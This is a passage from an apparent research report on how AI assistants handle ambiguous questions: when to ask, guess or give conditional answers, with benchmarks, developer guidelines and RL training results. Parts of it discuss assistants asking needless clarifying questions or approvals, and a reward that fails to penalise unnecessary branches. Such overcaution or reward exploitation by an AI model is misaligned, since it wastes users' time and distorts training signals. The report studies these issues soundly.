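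The timings can be used to roughly check the example's made-up values of *a* and *r*. At about four words a second, "in the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" takes a second and a half to read. Participants took about five seconds to choose an answer, roughly three times as long, which is close to the example's ratio of *a* to *r*. The true ratio for a chat assistant is probably higher, because typing an answer would take longer and the user has to wait for the second reply. A higher ratio favours branches when each one is short.

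Dutta and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions by an average of 0.53 per conversation but added 1.71 repeated questions. The instruction was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong assumption is more than about three times as bad for the user as a repeated question. Counting the time spent on useful questions would raise that threshold.

### Tasks with many open details, and users with unusual preferences

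Unlike a question about *Annie*, which leaves out one detail, a request for a travel itinerary leaves out dozens. The assistant may learn a lot about the rest from one answer, since someone who chooses a museum over a café probably wants other museums too. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this kind of request mathematically.

In their model, a request leaves *n* yes-or-no details open. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite preferences, and each user departs from the group's preference on any given detail with some probability, which they call the noise rate. The assistant knows how common each preference is but doesn't know which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* of the details and fills in the others with its best guesses. If *B* of those guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

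U = n − k − B

so a question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose an itinerary has eight open details, 90% of users prefer museums throughout, and the other 10% prefer cafés throughout. If the assistant asks nothing and plans for museums, the majority get a benefit of 8 and the minority get 0, for an average of 7.2. If it asks one question, it learns the user's group and gets the other seven details right, so everyone gets 7. Asking nothing is better on average, but it gives one user in ten an itinerary that is wrong in every detail.

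The best policy depends on how many details are open. With thirty open details, guessing produces three errors per user on average, and one question counts as much as one error, so asking is better. In this noise-free example, the two policies do equally well at ten details. Noise weakens the case for asking because each answer reveals less about the other details. Park and colleagues prove that when the two groups are the same size and there are more than two details, asking one question is best at some noise rates and asking none is best at others.

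They then give more weight to the users who are served worst. When the noise is low, moderate extra weight increases the best number of questions, but extreme weight brings it back down to zero. This happens because, with any noise at all, some user may disagree with every guess the assistant makes, and that user gets no benefit no matter how many questions the assistant asks first.

Park and colleagues also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and set the penalty for asking a question at 0.3 of the penalty for a wrong guess. On average, asking only one or two questions wasn't worthwhile, and asking four was best. As they gave more weight to the worst-served people, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. Four isn't a sensible target for other tasks,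 because nobody in this simulation got tired or answered wrongly, and every question carried the same penalty.

The finding about minorities also applies to single questions. In the 90/7/3 case, committing to the 2014 film gives an average loss of only 1, but a loss of 10 for each user in the minority. If these users are mostly older people who grew up with the 1982 film, the same people will be worse off whenever a question could refer to an older or a newer version of something. A designer who wants to protect them can lower the threshold for adding a branch, or use evidence about the particular user instead of the average one. Park and colleagues consider only guessing and asking, but a conditional answer would also help these users without requiring the majority to answer a question.

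### Rules by number of readings

An assistant can rarely estimate all these downsides well, so a designer may want a simpler rule. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on the number of options. This benchmark tests assistants that answer from retrieved documents over several turns, such as a chatbot on a bank's website. It compares their responses to underspecified questions with reference replies that follow three patterns.

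| Number of options | Pattern of the reply | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Few (2–3) | Give a short description or answer for each, then ask which one the user means | Two astronauts, with a clause about each |
| Medium (4–8) | List the options without explaining them, then ask | Four fast food chains |
| Many, or no clear limit | Ask openly what the user has in mind | "Which modern smart design segment are you talking about?" |

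They call the first two patterns "hedging", although both name specific readings.

The cost model leads to a similar cut-off. Suppose the readings are all equally likely, with W = 10, r = 1 and a = 3 as before. Answering all *n* readings costs n − 1, so the cost of branching is lower than that of asking for two or three readings, equal for four and higher from five upward. This agreement is only weak evidence for the cut-off, since the costs are invented and the benchmark doesn't compare different cut-offs. The benchmark's own examples don't strictly follow the rule either. Its reply about astronauts acknowledges that the user could mean many of them, then describes two.

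The language models that Rosenthal and colleagues tested did consistently badly on underspecified questions, even though the prompt told them to request clarification in such cases. They mostly assumed one reading and answered it. The models were open-weight ones such as GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3, which are well behind the current best. The scoring may also have counted some good replies as failures. Another language model judged whether each reply asked the user for the missing information, so a complete conditional answer that didn't end with a question would probably have failed.

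Such a reply may not need a question at the end. If it already lists all three actresses with their films, the assistant has no use for the answer to "Which one did you mean?" The question makes sense if the branches are only summaries, or if the assistant's next step depends on the user's choice.

With those changes, a workable set of rules is:

1. Drop any reading whose probability is clearly below r/W.
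2. If a single answer is right under all the remaining readings, give it without branches.
3. If only one reading remains, answer it and name it in a few words.
4. If two or three remain, answer each of them.
5. If four to eight remain, list them and ask which one the user means.
6. If there are more, or if the possibilities don't form a clear list, ask an open question.

The fifth rule has an exception for very short answers. If each branch is only a name and a year, *r* might be 0.5, and six branches would come to 2.5, still less than a question. The sixth rule covers questions such as "What's the weather like?"

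### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines telling their models to work out the likely meaning of a request first and to ask only when that fails.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec*, a model that can't tell what the user wants should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating assumptions", and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and avoid trivial questions. This is close to the policy that Park and colleagues found best on average, and it has the same weakness for users who aren't average.

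In one of the document's examples of a robust answer, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the model can't tell whether a child is asking or listening. The approved reply is that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. This works for a child and is at least harmless for an adult, whereas a conditional answer ("if you're an adult, no") would tell a child that the tooth fairy isn't real. "Who played Annie?" has no robust answer, because no name is right for all three versions.

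Another example combines a stated assumption with a question. A user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model lists its plans, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before booking anything. One question covers every open detail, which suits a task with so many of them. OpenAI also warns that asking people to confirm trivial steps could teach them to approve everything automatically. The cost model omits this effect. Each needless question makes the answer to the next one less informative, so asking too often does harm beyond the time it takes.

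OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said it made the update because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how earlier conversations, stored memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what a user wants. In the cost model, context changes the probabilities. If a user has been discussing musicals from the 1980s, the probability that they mean the 1982 film may rise from 25% to 90%, and the other branches are no longer worth reading.

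In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts section by section. In his summary of the new guidance, a model should use context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. When a question is ambiguous, the model should "cover all its bases" if possible, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. That phrase is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, but it is closer to a conditional answer than the "safe guess" of 2025. The change in practice may be small, since he considers the two versions similar overall. OpenAI also now lets users override the rule about controlling side effects, which nobody could override before, though this matters mainly for assistants that take actions.

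Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes much the same approach. Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The document's list of annoying behaviours includes asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs.

Suppose a company deploys Claude with the instruction to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The company may have wanted English in all cases, or it may have wanted formal language and not thought about French speakers. If nothing else settles which it meant, Anthropic suggests that Claude might branch by replying formally in both languages. The reply is longer, but it covers both readings without requiring the company or the user to answer a question. Asking the company would be difficult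 because it usually isn't there to respond.

Anthropic's advice to developers puts more of the work on the person writing the instructions. *Prompting best practices* recommends requesting extra work explicitly instead of relying on the model to infer it from a vague prompt. It also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, since anything that confuses the colleague will confuse Claude too. This is reasonable advice for a developer who will use one prompt thousands of times, but it is less useful for someone asking about a film without knowing that there are several versions. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to Anthropic's newest public model, lists agents that ask for approvals they don't need among the problems a developer may have to correct.

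Neither "as appropriate" nor "genuine ambiguity" has a defined threshold, so two models could follow the same guidance and still treat "Who played Annie?" differently. Developers who need consistent behaviour have to write more specific instructions. A film website's developers might tell its assistant to answer for up to three versions, giving the year of each, and to ask only when there are more. A pharmacy's assistant would need a much lower threshold for asking, and instructions to ask for the patient's age if the conversation doesn't reveal it.

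## Writing the branches and their conditions

A condition can concern what the user means or what is true of the user. "If you mean the 1982 film" is a meaning condition, and "if you were resident all year" is a circumstance condition. The question "Can I claim the grant?" may clearly refer to one grant, but the answer still depends on facts the question leaves out.

Users can usually settle a meaning condition at once because they know which film they meant. To settle a circumstance condition, they may have to look up dates or find a document. The two kinds also have different consequences when users remember the answer but forget the condition.

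### When a reader drops the if-clause

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them" in 1956. The biscuits are there whether or not anyone wants them, and the if-clause only explains why the speaker mentions them. Philosophers call such sentences biscuit conditionals or relevance conditionals (Egré and Rott 2021, *Notes to The Logic of Conditionals*). Mulligan and Rawlins (2023) contrast them with hypothetical conditionals, in which the main clause depends on the if-clause. "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" is normally hypothetical.

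In *Conditional Assertions and "Biscuit" Conditionals*, DeRose and Grandy (1999) test for a biscuit conditional by asking what happens if the condition is false. After a biscuit conditional, that question can only be a joke, as in "And where are the biscuits if I don't want any?" The same test separates the two kinds of condition in a reply. "And can I claim the grant if I wasn't resident all year?" is a sensible question, while "And who played Annie in the 1982 film if I don't mean the 1982 film?" is a joke.

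A branch with a meaning condition can therefore survive without its if-clause, but only if the rest of the sentence identifies the reading.

| Branch | What remains without the if-clause | Is it still true? |
|---|---|---|
| "If you mean the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film." | "Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film." | Yes, for everyone |
| "If you mean the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn." | "Aileen Quinn." | Only as an answer about that film |
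| "If you were resident all year, you can claim the grant." | "You can claim the grant." | Only for people who were resident all year |
| "People who were resident all year can claim the grant." | The whole sentence | Yes, for everyone |

The top branch is clumsy because it names the film twice. The writer can delete the if-clause and keep "Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film." The short version below it has the same weakness as a phrase Mulligan and Rawlins discuss, "behind the desk", which by itself leaves open whose point of view counts.

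Making the condition the subject of the sentence, as in the bottom row, partly solves the problem with circumstance conditions. The sentence is then true no matter who reads it, although a reader can still wrongly assume that it applies to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) favours the view that a speaker who states a conditional asserts nothing about the main clause if the condition turns out to be false. If the only branch covers people who were resident all year, someone who arrived in March gets no answer and may assume that they can't claim, when the rules might allow them a smaller grant.

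A condition can also mislead when it makes no difference. In the encyclopedia's example, a speaker believes that a match will be cancelled because all the players have flu. "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" fits that belief but falsely suggests that the weather matters. A needless residence condition could likewise lead someone not to claim a grant they are entitled to.

### ConditionalQA and answers that depend on circumstances

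*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) contains 3,427 questions on 652 pages of British government guidance. Crowdworkers in the UK saw only a page's section titles and opening, then invented a situation and wrote a question about it. Other workers read the full page, wrote the answers and marked as conditions any requirements that the situation neither met nor ruled out.

In one example, Ann's husband has died and she needs help with the funeral, and the question is whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. She meets the relationship rule because she was his wife, so the answer doesn't need to mention that rule. The reference answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK and "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work.

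Both conditions can be true at once, so Ann could get both a yes and a no. The "no" is also too strong, because the guidance says only that she *might* not get the payment if another relative is in work. A better reply would be "Ann may get the payment if the funeral is in the UK and none of her husband's other close relatives is in work. If one of them is, the government might refuse."

Just under a quarter of the questions (803) needed conditional answers. For 390 of those, the reference has only one answer and nothing for people who don't meet its condition. For instance, a landowner asks whether they can still appeal after their request to cut down a tree was rejected 20 days ago. The reference answer is "yes", if the tree replacement notice hasn't yet taken effect. The landowner has to infer what happens once the notice takes effect.

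Sun and colleagues score each answer by multiplying its exact-match score (1 if the answer is exactly right, 0 otherwise) by the F1 score of its list of conditions. If a correct answer needs two conditions and the system lists only one of them, the answer scores 0.67. If it needs no conditions, listing one anyway reduces its score to 0. When a system gives more answers than the reference, they multiply its total score by e^(1 − m/n), where *m* is the number of answers it gives and *n* is the number in the reference. Giving three answers instead of two therefore reduces the total by 39%.

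The three systems tested in 2021 did poorly. The best one answered 44.4% of the test correctly, or 35.0% when conditions were counted too. On the questions with conditional answers, its score fell from 45.2% to 4.7% when conditions were counted. All three systems got their best overall results by never listing a condition, because three quarters of the questions needed none.

People found the conditions difficult too. On a sample of 80 questions, human annotators scored 82.6% for answers alone and 73.3% when the conditions were scored as well. On the questions in that sample with conditional answers, they scored 74.7% and 48.3%. Some of that gap probably comes from disagreement about which requirements are worth listing.

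Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, improved the results by dividing the work into steps:

1. The model finds every condition in the document and records whether the user must meet all of them or just one.
2. It checks each condition against the user's description and labels it satisfied, contradicted or not mentioned.
3. A short program works out which of the unmentioned conditions still matter.
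4. The model writes the answer and lists only those.

In their example, a benefit requires that the applicant's partner is the child's biological father or has lived with her for at least three years. The user has already said that the partner is the father, so asking how long the couple has lived together would be pointless.

With GPT-3.5, the method raised the score for answers with their conditions from 23.9% to 52.9%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 45.4%, which is most of that gain. The score for answers alone rose much less, from 59.5% to 64.6%, so the plain prompt had mainly been failing on the conditions.

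Problems remained in later tests. *MDCR* (2024) found that models dropped conditions an answer needed and added irrelevant ones, even when the prompt explained how the conditions were related. In *KGCaRe*, Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) still describe conditions spread across different sections of a document as a key difficulty. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, so current models are presumably better at this.

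### CondAmbigQA and the value of stating conditions first

ConditionalQA mostly tests circumstance conditions. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers meaning conditions, using 2,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. One of them is "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The government suspended domestic exchange of dollars for gold in 1933, removed the gold reserve requirement for the currency in 1968, and ended international exchange in 1971.

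AmbigQA's annotators had written a precise question for each answer. Li and colleagues instead took the conditions from retrieved text. GPT-4o first screened out questions whose ambiguity made no real difference to the answer. A search system then found relevant Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o used them to draft conditions, answers and citations. Six people, four of them PhD candidates, checked the drafts and sent back those that needed work. They accepted 40% of the drafts unchanged and 85% after two more rounds of feedback.

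The benchmark has three main measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The condition score measures how well the model's conditions match the reference conditions, as judged by another language model.
- The answer score does the same for the answers, with heavy penalties for missing details.
- The citation score is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the reference.

A separate count shows whether the model gave too many answers or too few. The judge's scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.88 for conditions and 0.83 for answers), but the sample had only 20 examples.

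Li and colleagues compared a model's answers from the same passages when it answered directly, when it wrote its own conditions and answered under each, and when it received the reference conditions.

| Setting | Answer score, average of eight models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Wrote conditions first | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Received the reference conditions | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

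In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that writing conditions first raised the answer score by 11.75 percentage points, a relative gain of about 60%, and that receiving the reference conditions added another 7.15 points. An earlier version, with only 200 questions, reported gains of 20% and 5%. Citations also improved, with GPT-4o's citation score rising from 0.38 to 0.87 when it wrote conditions first.

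It's less clear that the conditions themselves caused the improvement. The prompt for direct answers contained only an instruction to answer the question, while the prompt for conditions called for up to five conditions with an answer to each. A model that gave only one date for the gold standard would have lost points for leaving out the others. A fairer comparison would be with a model told to list every answer without conditions, but the study didn't include one.

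GPT-4o also helped write the reference answers it was scored against, which probably raised its scores. Without GPT-4o, the average gain from writing conditions first is about 9 points. Even the improved scores are modest, since Li and colleagues treat anything from 0.30 to 0.45 as only partly adequate. Four of the eight models gave about one answer too many per question, so asking for conditions may also lead models to write too many branches.

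A condition that works well in a benchmark may not work well for a user. For "When did the show Last Man Standing start?", the reference answers are 2011, when it premiered on ABC, and 2018, when it returned on Fox. The condition for 2011 describes a sitcom that aired on ABC and that Fox later picked up. The condition for 2018 describes a show that ABC cancelled and Fox continued. Both descriptions are true of the same show, so neither helps a user choose between the dates. "On ABC" and "on Fox" would be shorter and would distinguish them.

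### A drafting procedure

Once the assistant has decided which readings or circumstances to cover, it can draft the branches as follows.

1. Choose conditions that the user can check. "Not counting the extra episode released on video" is easier to check than "not counting the OVA". If a condition depends on a document, the reply should mention which one.

2. Merge branches that have the same answer, so that the user doesn't have to work out a distinction that changes nothing.

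3. Make the conditions exclusive where possible, so that nobody matches two branches with different answers. Where two rules can both apply, as in Ann's case, the reply has to explain which takes priority. If several conditions belong to one branch, it should also be clear whether the user must meet all of them or any one of them.

4. Put the most likely branch first. A reader who stops after one sentence then has the best chance of getting the right answer. An exception is worth making when a less likely branch concerns serious harm, such as a lower dose of a medicine for people with kidney disease.

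5. Make each branch stand alone. "Otherwise", "the latter" and "in that case" lose their meaning when someone copies a single line into an email. "People who arrived during the year can claim half" is safer than "Otherwise, half", at the price of a few more words.

6. Mention what the reply leaves out, as specifically as possible. "This doesn't cover stage productions" tells a theatregoer to ask again. "Other interpretations may exist" applies to almost any question and helps nobody.

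Any hedge should reflect doubt about the answer under its condition, not doubt about whether the condition applies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a road has a 20% chance of being impassable if it snows, and that conditional chance stays at 20% when the forecast chance of snow falls from 50% to 25%. Few users may mean the 1999 version of *Annie*, but that is no reason to write that Alicia Morton "possibly" played the part. The low probability of that reading only affects where the branch goes in the reply, or whether it is included.

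### Rewriting a poor answer

Suppose that an assistant drafts this reply to the question about the gold standard:

> It was 1968 if you mean legally, 1933 if you mean domestically, and 1971 if you mean internationally or are thinking of Nixon's decision.

The opening sentence contains no information and can go. "The legal side" is a poor condition because all three changes had legal effects. Naming the actual change in each branch solves that problem. It also shows that the last two branches describe the same event, since President Nixon's decision was the one that ended international exchange. Merging them leaves three branches that don't overlap:

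> The answer is 1933 if you mean the end of exchanging dollars for gold within the country, 1968 if you mean the end of required gold reserves, and 1971 if you mean the end of exchanging dollars for gold internationally.

The order is still wrong, because most people who ask probably want 1971, when the last major link to gold ended. That branch should come first unless the user has been asking about the Great Depression, in which case 1933 should.

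The branches also can't stand alone, because "1933" is only right together with its if-clause. Turning each into a full sentence makes the if-clauses unnecessary:

> President Nixon ended the international exchange of dollars for gold in 1971. The government suspended the exchange of dollars for gold within the United States in 1933. In 1968, the law stopped requiring gold reserves behind the currency.

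Every sentence is now true by itself, but none uses the words of the question, so the user has to work out which date answers it. The 1968 change also gets as much space as the others, although few users will want it. The final version fixes both problems:

> The United States finally left the gold standard in 1971, when President Nixon ended the international exchange of dollars for gold. People in the United States had been unable to exchange dollars for gold since 1933. The government also took smaller steps, including one in 1968.

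This is about as long as the original draft. A user who reads only the first sentence gets the most likely answer, and a user who needed 1933 can see why that date differs.

### Choosing a layout

The final version above is a default with a short alternative, which suits questions where one reading is much more likely than the rest. Most users can stop after reading the default, but a user who needs the alternative may stop there too. Stating the default's condition in the first sentence helps, as in "Greater St. Louis has more people than the Kansas City area, though Kansas City is larger within its city limits."

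A list works better when three or more branches are about equally likely and have short answers. Users can find the condition that applies to them and ignore the rest. Each line should start with its condition, and the conditions should all follow the same pattern, such as a year or a country. When a single answer depends on several of the user's circumstances, the list can hold those conditions instead, under a line such as "You can claim if all of these are true." Lists are awkward in spoken replies.

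Tables are useful when two things vary at once. "Which is bigger, Kansas City or St. Louis?" is another question from CondAmbigQA, and a table can show both measures for both cities:

| Measure | Kansas City | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Population within the city limits | About 480,000 (2017); larger | Smaller |
| Population of the metropolitan area | 2.2 million | 2.8 million; larger |

A table is too much for someone who only wanted to know which city is bigger, but it would suit someone comparing the two in detail. Tables also separate answers from their conditions more than any other layout. A reader can't tell what "2.2 million" refers to without its row and column headings, so a table is a poor choice for answers people are likely to copy.

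Continuous prose has room to explain why the answers differ, which helps when the branches are stages in one story or when users may not understand the conditions. ASQA's long-form answers use this layout. But a user with a simple question has to read the whole paragraph to find the relevant sentence, and can easily miss a condition in the middle.

CondAmbigQA doesn't show which layout is best for users, because its models returned their conditions and answers as structured data for a program to read. Until someone tests the layouts with users, a reasonable policy is to give a default answer with a short alternative when one reading dominates, and a list when none does. Tables and longer prose can be reserved for questions whose conditions take more than a few words to state.

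## Training a model to give conditional answers

A developer can ask for conditional answers in a prompt, but the prompt may have to counteract tendencies the model learned in training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Several parts of this process favour replies that commit to one reading of the question.

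### Why ordinary training favours committing

Raters usually judge a single reply without seeing how the conversation continues. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models rarely ask clarifying questions, though they didn't study raters directly. A rater comparing replies to "Who played Annie?" may prefer "Quvenzhané Wallis" to "Which version do you mean?" because the question hasn't yet given the user an answer.

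Majority voting adds another bias. Suppose three of five raters have the 2014 film in mind and two have the 1982 film. A reply that names only Wallis beats one that names only Aileen Quinn by three votes to two, and the training data may record only that the first reply was better. A conditional answer might also lose to the Wallis reply, because three of the raters would find the second branch unnecessary.

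People who rate the same pair of replies often disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair, and found clear disagreement about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Among the disagreements that the researchers classified by hand, an underspecified request contributed to about a fifth, and differences in length contributed to about twice as many. For example, the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" has two reasonable readings. One reply was an introduction in the role of a database server, and the other was a command prompt ready for input.

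The reward models tested mostly failed to reflect these splits among raters. One model, which predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. Training a language model on those scores therefore pushes it toward one reading almost as strongly as if every user meant that reading. Reward models that predicted a range of scores instead of a single one detected disagreement better, but their best AUROC was only 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

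Developers also use language models as judges, which seem to be biased mainly against clarifying questions. On underspecified requests, a judge in *Diverging Preferences* gave replies that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.94. On another benchmark, replies that asked for clarification lost five of six comparisons, though that is a tiny sample. Neither test compared conditional answers with answers that commit to one reading, but training against such a judge will probably discourage questions more than conditional answers.

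### Judging a reply by its outcome

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed judging a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. They simulated one user for each correct answer in the data. Each simulated user replied to the clarifying question, the model answered, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. For "Who played Annie?", answering "Wallis" satisfies one user in three, while a good clarifying question can satisfy all three. A clarifying question was preferred only if it satisfied more users than a direct answer did.

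The tests used AmbigQA and three small models that are now old. The table gives the F1 score between the answers users received and the answers they wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus a reward model based on single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
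| The same examples, plus scoring by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring by outcome clearly beat the ordinary reward model. But scores also rose on questions with only one listed answer, so part of the gain is unrelated to ambiguity. The simulated users also knew the answer they wanted. The researchers removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies may still have hinted at it.

The models were much worse at learning when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time, and its choices matched the human ambiguity labels in 53.7% of cases. Choosing at random at the same rate would have matched them in 52.1%.

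Replies with several answers were left for future work. The same scoring could apply to them by counting the users whose answer appears somewhere in the reply. But adding another branch never lowers this score, so training would also need a penalty for unnecessary branches.

### Saparina and Lapata's two rewards

Saparina and Lapata use one reward for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, meaning questions with only one correct answer in the data. The training needs a list of correct answers for each question but no written conditions. Such lists are fairly easy to get, because they arise whenever annotators give different answers to the same question. Training works as follows:

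1. The model receives a question with its context, such as a news story or a description of a database. The prompt tells it to reason about what the user might mean and then give up to five pairs, each with a reading and an answer.
2. The model writes 16 replies to the question.
3. A program compares every answer in a reply with every correct answer. For ordinary text, the similarity score is based on shared words. For database queries, it is 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 otherwise.
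4. The program matches the model's answers to the correct ones so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each answer can be used only once, so repeating a correct answer earns nothing extra.
5. If the question has several correct answers, the reward is recall, which is the total similarity divided by the number of correct answers. If it has only one, the reward is precision, which is the total similarity divided by the number of answers the model gave.
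6. Reinforcement learning makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. It skips questions on which all 16 replies did equally well or equally badly, since they provide no contrast.

One of their examples uses a story about the singer Hilary Duff that mentions her husband, Mike Comrie, and their son, Luca. The user asks how long the couple were married before they had a child, then asks "What is his name?" The table compares this second question with a clear one about the same story, added for this report.

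| Question | Answers given | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "What is his name?" (two correct answers) | Mike Comrie | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| | Mike Comrie; Luca | 2/2 = 1 |
| | Mike Comrie; Luca; three wrong answers | 2/2 = 1 |
| "What is her husband's name?" (one correct answer) | Mike Comrie | 1/1 = 1 |
| | Mike Comrie; Luca | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| | Mike Comrie; four wrong answers | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Wording also affects the score. If the model answers "His name was Luca" and the correct answer is "Luca", the similarity is only 0.4, so a reply that covers both people scores 0.7 instead of 1.

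The third row shows a weakness, because extra branches don't lower the reward once a question counts as ambiguous. The trained model's actual reply to this question had five pairs. The first two correctly gave the husband's name and the son's. The third and fifth repeated the husband's name in other words, and the fourth stated that the question was ambiguous and answered "Unknown." Under the recall rule, this reply would earn the full reward.

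### How the training mix affects branching

Only 741 of the 6,468 training questions in the first dataset were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated these until there were three ambiguous questions for every clear one. If they kept all the clear questions, each ambiguous one must have appeared about 23 times.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose the model knows two possible answers but can't tell whether the question is ambiguous, and let *q* be the share of ambiguous questions in training. Listing both answers earns 1 on an ambiguous question and 0.5 on a clear one. Committing earns 0.5 on an ambiguous question and, if the model picks the right answer, 1 on a clear one. The average rewards are therefore

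listing: q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.5q

committing: 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q

Listing scores higher than committing whenever *q* is above 50%. In the original data, *q* is about 11%, so committing scores 0.94 and listing scores 0.56. In the rebalanced data, *q* is 75%, so committing scores 0.63 and listing scores 0.88.

The experiments fit this calculation. Rebalancing raised the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found all the correct answers from 15.5% to 61.0%, but it lowered precision on clear questions from 82.1% to 40.7%. A developer can thus shift a model between committing to one answer and over-branching just by changing the mix of training questions. The three-to-one ratio suits a test of coverage, but it is probably too high for an assistant whose users mostly ask clear questions.

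### What the training achieved

Saparina and Lapata call the trained model IntentRL. It is a version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. They tested it on two main datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions about short passages, such as the one about Hilary Duff. Ambrosia contains requests to turn into SQL, a language for querying databases.

In the table, recall is the share of correct answers that the model found, and full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which it found all of them. Precision is the share of the model's answers that were correct. All figures are percentages. The supervised model learned by imitating lists of correct answers without readings, while the others paired each answer with a reading.

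| | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abg-CoQA** | | | | |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 62.3 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 63.1 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 48.1 | 20.3 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| IntentRL | 78.1 | 61.0 | 53.5 | 40.7 |
| **Ambrosia** | | | | |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 22.5 | 3.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
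| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 46.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 72.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| IntentRL | 82.4 | 74.1 | 77.5 | 74.7 |

On Ambrosia, a model that could hardly do the task before IntentRL training ended up well ahead of a much larger prompted model in both coverage and precision. The answers were easy to check, because a program could run each query and compare the results.

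On Abg-CoQA, training improved coverage but did not reduce over-branching. When a question was clear, nearly 60% of IntentRL's answers were wrong or unnecessary, about the same as before training. Since 88% of the test questions were clear, most users of such an assistant would read branches they didn't need. That may still be preferable in safety-critical settings, where Saparina and Lapata argue that too many plausible readings are better than one wrong guess.

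Supervised training had the opposite problem on Abg-CoQA. The model mostly learned to commit to a single answer, even though its training data had also been rebalanced toward ambiguous questions.

IntentRL also did fairly well on AmbiQT, a set of database requests it hadn't trained on. One request, "How many singers do we have?", could refer to a table of artists or a table of performers. IntentRL found every correct query for 49.1% of the requests, compared with 21.9% for the supervised model and 38.2% for the large prompted one. The large model's precision was higher, at 63.2% compared with IntentRL's 58.2%. Every AmbiQT request in the test was ambiguous, so the test didn't measure over-branching on clear requests.

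Similar training also worked on small Gemma and Llama models. IntentRL's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge changed by less than one point. How much a current frontier model would gain is less clear, since it probably needs less help finding the possible readings of a question.

### Whether the readings fit the answers

The rewards depend only on the answers, so a model could get the full reward even if its conditions were useless. To check the conditions, Saparina and Lapata took 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, which produced 172 pairs of readings and answers, and had three people judge whether each reading fitted its answer. On average, the judges approved 90.0% of the pairs for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia.

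That is a good result for conditions that the training never directly rewarded, but the test was easy to pass. Annotators could approve a pair even when its answer was wrong, and they judged each pair separately, so two pairs with the same meaning could both pass. The study also didn't test whether someone with a particular reading in mind could find the right branch.

When the researchers looked at failures on the same questions, they found several kinds:

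- On Abg-CoQA, the model sometimes ignored earlier turns of the conversation.
- It sometimes gave a valid reading with the wrong answer, such as a fact about a different person.
- Some readings only stated that the question was ambiguous.
- On Ambrosia, some readings repeated the question in other words without settling what it meant.
- Some database queries didn't match their readings, and others didn't run at all.
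- The model often repeated a reading. For database requests, a program can remove many of these repeats by comparing the queries' results.

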